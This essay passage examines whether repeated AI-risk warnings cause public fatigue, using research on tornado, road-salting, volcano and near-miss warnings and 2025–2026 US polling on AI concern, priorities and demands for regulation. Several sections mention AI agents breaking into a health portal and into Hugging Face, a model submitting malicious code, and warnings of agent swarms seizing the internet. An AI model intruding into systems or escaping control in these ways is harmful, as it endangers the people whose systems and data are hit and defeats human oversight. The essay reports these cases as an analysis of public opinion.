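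Other researchers have found no effect of false alarms on behaviour. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. On average, they thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the true figure in their counties was about 87%. Neither the true rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted, perhaps because people who have sheltered unnecessarily remember the false alarm better. Respondents expected to feel mostly relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, though 38% said they would second-guess the next warning.

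People may tell a pollster they would respond to a warning and then not do so. Casualty figures don't have that weakness, so they are probably the best evidence that false alarms do harm, even though they can't show why. Survey results also conflict. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond. Most studies of hurricanes and floods have found no cry-wolf effect, as Trainor and colleagues note.

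Some people who seem to ignore a warning have nowhere to go. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on a single day in 2017. Although the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, the survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but many had no safe place to shelter. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. The study could not include interviews with the people who died, who may have paid less attention.

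Someone who hears that AI could escape human control is in a similar position, because they can't protect themselves by taking shelter. If they carry on as usual, an observer could easily mistake their helplessness for warning fatigue.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, but they will then miss more real dangers. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this trade-off on students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details.

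On each of 60 winter nights, the students decided whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer recommended salt. The roads froze on 18 nights in every version. The results below are from 354 students, including a comparison group who got no advice.

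| Chance of freezing needed for a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust (1–6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than expected by chance, judging by the comparison group's decisions. Students trusted the advice least when it produced the most false alarms, a modest cry-wolf effect. Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to compliance. The advice with the fewest false alarms had no influence, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

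Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. The false-alarm rates in the experiment were all between 53% and 68%, so the results don't show how people would react to a source that was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The 20% threshold was the best one for the company because salting cost a fifth as much as the penalty. At that threshold, four false alarms are worth accepting for every real freeze. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet applies the same reasoning to the fable, arguing that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack. For a possible catastrophe, then, a long run of false alarms doesn't show that the warner was wrong to speak. But this calculation assumes that the farmers still come the hundredth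 time and that coming takes little effort, whereas stopping AI development for six months would be a far greater burden.

Volcano forecasters face a similar problem. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. Missed eruptions can damage trust for longer than false alarms. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified although no eruption followed, while the failure to warn people before the Nevado del Ruiz eruption in Colombia brought lasting criticism.

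### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Near misses often reassure people, though they should worry them more than an uneventful day does, because they reveal a weakness.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers tend to count a near miss as a success, so they feel safer and take more risk next time. In work with Matthew Cronin published in 2012, they found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost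 happened become more careful.

If a hurricane drops a tree a metre from a house, the owner can think "the house came through fine" and stay for the next storm, or think "another metre and it would have hit the bedroom" and leave. Researchers call the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, says in its magazine that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event, and that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens.

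Journalists can easily present the same AI incident as reassuring or as a warning. In covering the break-in at the Australian health portal, they could stress that the agent reached no personal information, or that the portal happened to hold none. In covering the malicious code from Mythos 5, which a maintainer rejected, they could say that the project's checks worked, or that the outcome depended on one person's judgement.

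One of these interpretations is usually more accurate, and asking what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again helps identify which. Maintainers review code partly to keep bad code out, so the rejection is some evidence of safety. The outcome in Australia was mostly luck. Reporting only that no harm occurred makes the two incidents seem equally reassuring.

Giving people more facts may not be enough. Dillon-Merrill (2020), the same researcher under a later name, writes that people with different near-miss experiences judge identical facts about a hazard differently, and that the story accompanying the facts can change how they react. But readers will soon stop believing a journalist who presents every incident as a disaster that almost happened.

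### Were the AI warnings false alarms?

A false alarm requires a prediction that failed. The three best-known AI warnings of recent years predicted less than many people remember.

| Warning | The danger | By when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2, February 2019 | People might use it for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | No date | OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
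| Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation | No date for the harm; it asked for a pause of at least six months | Developers did not pause |
| Statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, May 2023 | Human extinction | No date | Too early to judge |

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 comes closest to a false alarm, because it concerned a particular model and little seems to have happened after that model's release. However, OpenAI had described misuse as possible and had not predicted it. People later used better models to produce spam and fake articles.

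The open letter's signatories proposed a six-month pause. They did not predict a disaster by September 2023, though it is easy to remember the letter that way. The extinction statement, a single sentence, called for the risk to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed it, had said that spring that AI might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

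How much a year without a catastrophe should count against a warning depends on when the danger is supposed to begin. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert is right. If the expert has said that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, starting now, three years without one should lower his confidence to about 42% (0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and 0.73 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.42). If the expert has said that the danger begins in 2035, three quiet years before then should not change his confidence. In practice, he may feel in both cases that he has heard this before and nothing came of it.

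Still, the warnings' lack of dates is a weakness. Nobody can show that an undated warning is wrong, so the public can't use it to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A person who says "a 10% chance by 2035" takes more of a risk and deserves more credit if the estimate proves accurate.

Press coverage also made the warnings sound more definite. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes TIME magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted. The article treats much of that year's coverage as a panic. Someone who remembers the cover better than the cautious sentence behind it may well feel that the experts were wrong. Treating warnings as yes-or-no predictions in this way is also what most damages trust in volcano alerts.

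If dangerous AI arrives in the 2030s, the warnings of 2023 may look foolish just when people most need to listen. But AI has kept improving in ways the public can see, so the warnings may seem more plausible with time. Americans' worry about extinction dipped after 2023, as the cry-wolf effect would predict, but it partly recovered in 2025, which the effect would not predict.

### What happens when people hear a warning

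In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, so such warnings still had some effect. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which was higher throughout. This counts against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems like bias and misinformation.

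Telling people that a danger is close seems to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 Americans. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of them that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Support for measures such as retraining hardly changed, whichever date people read. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised their worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it was the most believable. If so, people who warn that little time is left may lose credibility before any deadline has passed.

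In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 letter and statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 with news of suicides linked to chatbots. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

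In one study, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages about AI and chose which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. The paper's abstract says extinction came last in every demographic group, but the results section puts it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

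This method only ranks messages against one another. A message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last because a message about children persuaded more. The researchers also wrote the messages themselves, three to a theme, and one badly worded message lowered the average for mental health. They openly want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation, and the lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which also produced the opinion research behind the paper. That gives them a reason to find out what works, but also to present a clear winner to other campaigners.

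None of these experiments can show fatigue, because each measured people's reactions only once. Fatigue would appear as a weaker response to the tenth warning than to the first. Many participants had probably already heard warnings about AI, so a weak reaction is as hard to interpret here as it was among the well-informed people at the Harvard talk.

### Warnings that people kept heeding

Public concern can outlast repeated predictions that don't come true. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the early Cold War and of climate catastrophe since at least the 1990s. Many people still take both seriously, although no nuclear war has happened and the worst climate forecasts have not come true. This suggests that public trust doesn't fall with every year that passes without a catastrophe.

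The examples are encouraging but selective, since people tend to forget the movements that lost their audience. Nuclear and climate campaigners could also point to real events, while people warning about AI in 2023 had nothing comparable. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly by noting that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and that many viewers remembered the bombing of others in the Second World War. Climate campaigners can point to hotter summers.

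Focus groups run by the firm Engagious found an account of one of the AI break-ins of summer 2026 more persuasive than warnings from AI company leaders. In late July, the firm tried to persuade groups of conservatives and liberals that AI could cause a catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm instead described how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, and participants began to find catastrophe plausible.

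This result is only suggestive, because the firm changed other parts of the script between the two rounds and was looking for persuasive messages. But it fits the research on near misses, because the account presented the break-in as a sign of worse to come. It also suggests that many Americans were not yet tired of hearing about rogue AI agents. Most of the participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, and many were horrified.

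## Whether concern turns into attention and demands

People who missed an AI break-in in the news can still be horrified when they hear about it. People may therefore stay worried about AI but pay little attention to it, a possibility that habituation, shifting baselines and distrust don't cover. A voter who tells every pollster that AI frightens her but forgets about it between polls puts hardly any pressure on politicians. If most people are like her, the pessimist could be right about the loss of vigilance even if nobody has become less alarmed.

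### How attention comes and goes

The economist Anthony Downs described how the public loses interest in problems in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. The problem exists and may be severe, but it alarms only specialists and campaigners.
2. The public suddenly discovers it, often because of a dramatic event, and feels confident that society can solve it.
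3. People realise how much a solution would cost them.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some get bored, and some find the subject so threatening that they avoid thinking about it.
5. The problem attracts only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created in the excitement often keep working.

Downs expected this to happen to problems that hurt only a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and don't stay exciting. The AI break-ins of 2026 fit this description fairly well. They hurt few people, and hundreds of millions enjoy using the same companies' chatbots. Mass unemployment caused by AI would fit badly, because so many people would feel it every day.

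The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis explains neglect differently. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. The pandemic was a good test because a frightening new danger arrived suddenly and, if the hypothesis is right, should have reduced worry about climate change.

Concern about the climate mostly held up during the COVID-19 pandemic. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern. Matthew Sisco and colleagues measured worry and attention separately and found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about the climate did not fall as worry about the virus rose.

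Attention therefore seems to be more limited than worry. A person can rate ten dangers as very worrying but can read only one article at a time. A war or a rise in food prices could stop people thinking about AI without changing how concerned they say they are about it.

### Expecting extinction, voting on prices

In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, run by the online magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, far more people worried about AI than treated it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

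| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not likely, or unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Expecting extinction made very little difference to whether people prioritised AI. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two priorities (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). These shares are rough because the figures are rounded, but at most about one in nine of those who expected extinction could have made AI a priority. Most of the voters who prioritised AI must have had another reason, such as jobs.

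It is too strong to say that these respondents don't care. They could choose only two issues, and someone who is behind on the rent may have picked two that felt more urgent. Others may think extinction is decades away, or that no candidate is offering to prevent it. Some of the 27% may not really believe what they told the pollster. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

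The best repeated poll question for checking whether people had stopped paying attention is Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem. It has no separate category for AI, but it counts answers about advances in computers and technology. These made up 1% of answers in April 2026, less than 0.5% from May to July, and 1% again in August and September. In a sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people, so the increase after the July break-ins could come from a handful of respondents. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% named the cost of living. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1% of Americans gave that answer.

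AI's importance has risen over a longer period, from a very low level. In January 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th out of 39 issues, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Later that year Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, said there was only "a certain amount of oxygen for the top issues" (quoted in techyes, 2026). He thought a new issue had to cause acute concern to become one of them, and that AI had not yet done so nationally.

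Concern about AI still had not turned into attention and demands by the midterm elections of 3 November. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported a Pew survey in which the economy was the top issue for voters of both parties. Three weeks later, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top of Gallup's list. The day before the vote, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which living costs came well ahead of AI.

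Americans therefore haven't tired of AI as a political issue, because they never gave it much priority. Its salience is low but was even lower a year earlier, so fatigue is a poor explanation. AI may still be near the start of Downs's cycle, in which case attention could fall later, after some event has made it a leading issue.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 several prominent people warned about rogue AI within about a week, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC7 San Francisco. Two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention. A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies didn't spend more time on safeguards. Sam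 Altman wrote that weekend that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Amodei's warning has a date, unlike the best-known warnings of 2023, but it is also conditional. If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, people could conclude either that he was wrong or that the safeguards worked.

*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans in a poll that ended on 20 September said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that figure would be a large audience. Noticing warnings about AI is very different from treating AI as a priority.

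Polls taken after the warnings found high levels of concern. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, in which 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University reported that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

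These figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Quinnipiac's 73% does not show a 30-point rise from the 43% who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with, and it telephoned a random sample, while YouGov polled volunteers online. Similarly, the 37% who told Politico that the risk was significant or almost certain are not comparable with the 27% who told The Argument that extinction was likely, because a risk can be significant without being likely.

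Only two questions allow a proper comparison, because the same pollster asked them before and after the warnings.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August) | 39% (17–20 September) | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 |

Sampling error could explain either change. Reuters gives its September poll a margin of error of 3 points, which implies a margin of about 4.2 points for a change between two such polls. The Reuters comparison is the better test of the warnings because its two polls were only a month apart. Quinnipiac's were six months apart, so a fall in concern during the spring could have hidden a rise in September. Still, the 39% was the highest figure since Reuters began asking in March, so concern may have been rising slowly.

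YouGov's polling gives more support for a rise. YouGov described Americans' concerns as "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September and reported growing worry in Britain that week. But any rise may have begun well before the warnings, and some of it probably reflects the gap between liberals and conservatives, which has widened in YouGov's polling since 2023.

The warnings most likely raised concern by a few points at most. That is a small effect for a week in which the heads of two leading AI companies asked their own industry to slow down. Distrust may partly explain it. In September, only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people may also have heard enough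 about AI over the summer to have already made up their minds.

The October polls can't show whether even a small rise lasted, because their questions were different. An Ipsos poll on 9–13 October, which Roser includes among the five American surveys, found that 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it was extremely good. In the AP-NORC poll that Scripps News reported that month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, almost the same share as YouGov found in May and June. The AP-NORC and YouGov polls differ in wording and method, but comparing them shows no sign of a lasting jump.

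### How much do the demands cost?

Americans look very vigilant about AI in one respect, their demand for safeguards. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

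However, giving answers like these takes no effort or sacrifice. They were also common long before the break-ins, as *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025) and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported.

| Choice offered | For caution | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly | 77% | 23% | Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) |
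| Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) |
| Make sure AI is safe, or keep a lead over other countries | 73% | 23% | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (Reuters) |
| Require independent safety standards even if development is slower | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University) |
| Pause development, or continue it for the benefits | 48% | 31% | Politico, September 2026 (Anadolu Agency) |

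The survey questions are worded too differently to show a trend, but support for caution was already so high in 2025 that we can't treat the 2026 figures as a reaction to that summer's events. The figures don't support the pessimist's view either, because large majorities would probably not be asking for slower and safer development if three years of chatbot mistakes had made people complacent.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions a downside, slower development, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for them slower development is a second benefit. The questions about foreign rivals are a better test because they mention something many voters would hate to lose, and respondents still chose caution by about three to one. But none of these questions asked whether people would pay higher prices or give up a tool they use every day.

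Support for a halt also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and only 30% chose a temporary stop. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who back a pause in one poll probably just want companies to take more care.

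Agreement weakens further when pollsters ask about details. Fox News (2026) found in May that voters largely agreed AI needed regulation, but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. Balara reports little agreement on who should regulate AI. Voters told The Argument that they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000, and that people hadn't yet thought through what the policy would involve.

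So the public's demand for safeguards is broad, and sincere enough to hold up when China is mentioned, but it is vague. Politicians have the public's permission to regulate but little guidance on what to do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own, so the demand isn't mainly for protection from rogue agents.

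### Marches, data centres and votes

Behaviour is better evidence of vigilance than survey answers, because it takes some effort. Some protests have been specifically about safety. On 11 July 2026, demonstrators marched through San Francisco under the name "Stop the AI Race" (photograph published with Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). The march took place before the Hugging Face break-in made the news, so the marchers were not reacting to it. But people who join a march about AI are unusually committed, and one march is very little evidence about everyone else.

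Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is much more widespread. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their community. This is still only a poll result, but it concerns something people would have to live near, and politicians have responded. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had courted private investment in data centres. By May 2026 he was also calling on developers to supply their own energy or pay for new power generation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

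Very little of this seems to be about safety. Shapiro's demand concerned energy, and Reuters mentions noise and other effects on local communities. Someone who objects to a data centre because of their electricity bill may have no opinion about rogue agents, and might drop the objection if the developer built its own power station. Such protests could still slow AI down, but counting them as vigilance about AI risk would be a mistake.

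Jobs also prompt demands for action. Voters told The Argument that they opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which Jain notes are already the most exposed to AI. People seem to ask for strong measures where they can see AI replacing workers, which supports Jain's view that personal experience turns worry into demands. It also means that years of contact with AI can lead people to make many political demands, few of them about catastrophic risk.

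The midterm elections are a poor test of concern about AI, because so few voters ranked it among their top issues and those who did care had no obvious way to express it with their vote. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. Yet in several other polls Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, and President Trump had played down fears that AI could destroy humanity. A vote for either party could therefore have come from someone who wanted stricter rules.

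### Do precautions need a frightened public?

Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that precautions depend on public alarm. If that were strictly true, a country where 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues would take almost no precautions.

Yet some precautions came from a small number of well-informed people. OpenAI postponed a model after its own researchers raised concerns. In September Altman urged AI companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in May that Trump, who had at first favoured light regulation, was reportedly considering oversight of new AI models. This was before the summer's break-ins became public, and while Congress felt little pressure from voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among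 voters' three most important issues in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation.

Public inattention may still be harmful. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on issues that voters ignore, because lobbyists know the subject well and politicians lose nothing by agreeing with them. On this view, a few attentive officials can be enough to secure precautions that AI companies accept, but not those that would cost the companies a lot of money. For example, a developer may willingly delay a model by six weeks but fight a law that lets a regulator delay it for a year.

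But politicians also consider what voters would do if they started paying attention, which the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion. Jain gives the example of abortion. Ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. An official who sees that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival has reason to fear a similar backlash after an AI disaster, even if hardly anyone mentions AI today. Concern can therefore encourage precautions while few voters are paying attention, as long as the concern lasts.

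Premise 4 is too strong, but a narrower version is plausible. Precautions that powerful companies oppose probably need public attention at some point, though that attention might not have to last. The United States created its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, when public interest in pollution was high, and the agency kept working after that interest declined. A few months of intense attention to AI could likewise leave behind a regulator with real powers.

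Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worries that it would take a crisis to trigger those months. For most dangers, a crisis is a harmful but workable way to get the public's attention, since there is time to act before the next one. But if people can't recover from the first grave AI failure, the public's attention would come too late to help.
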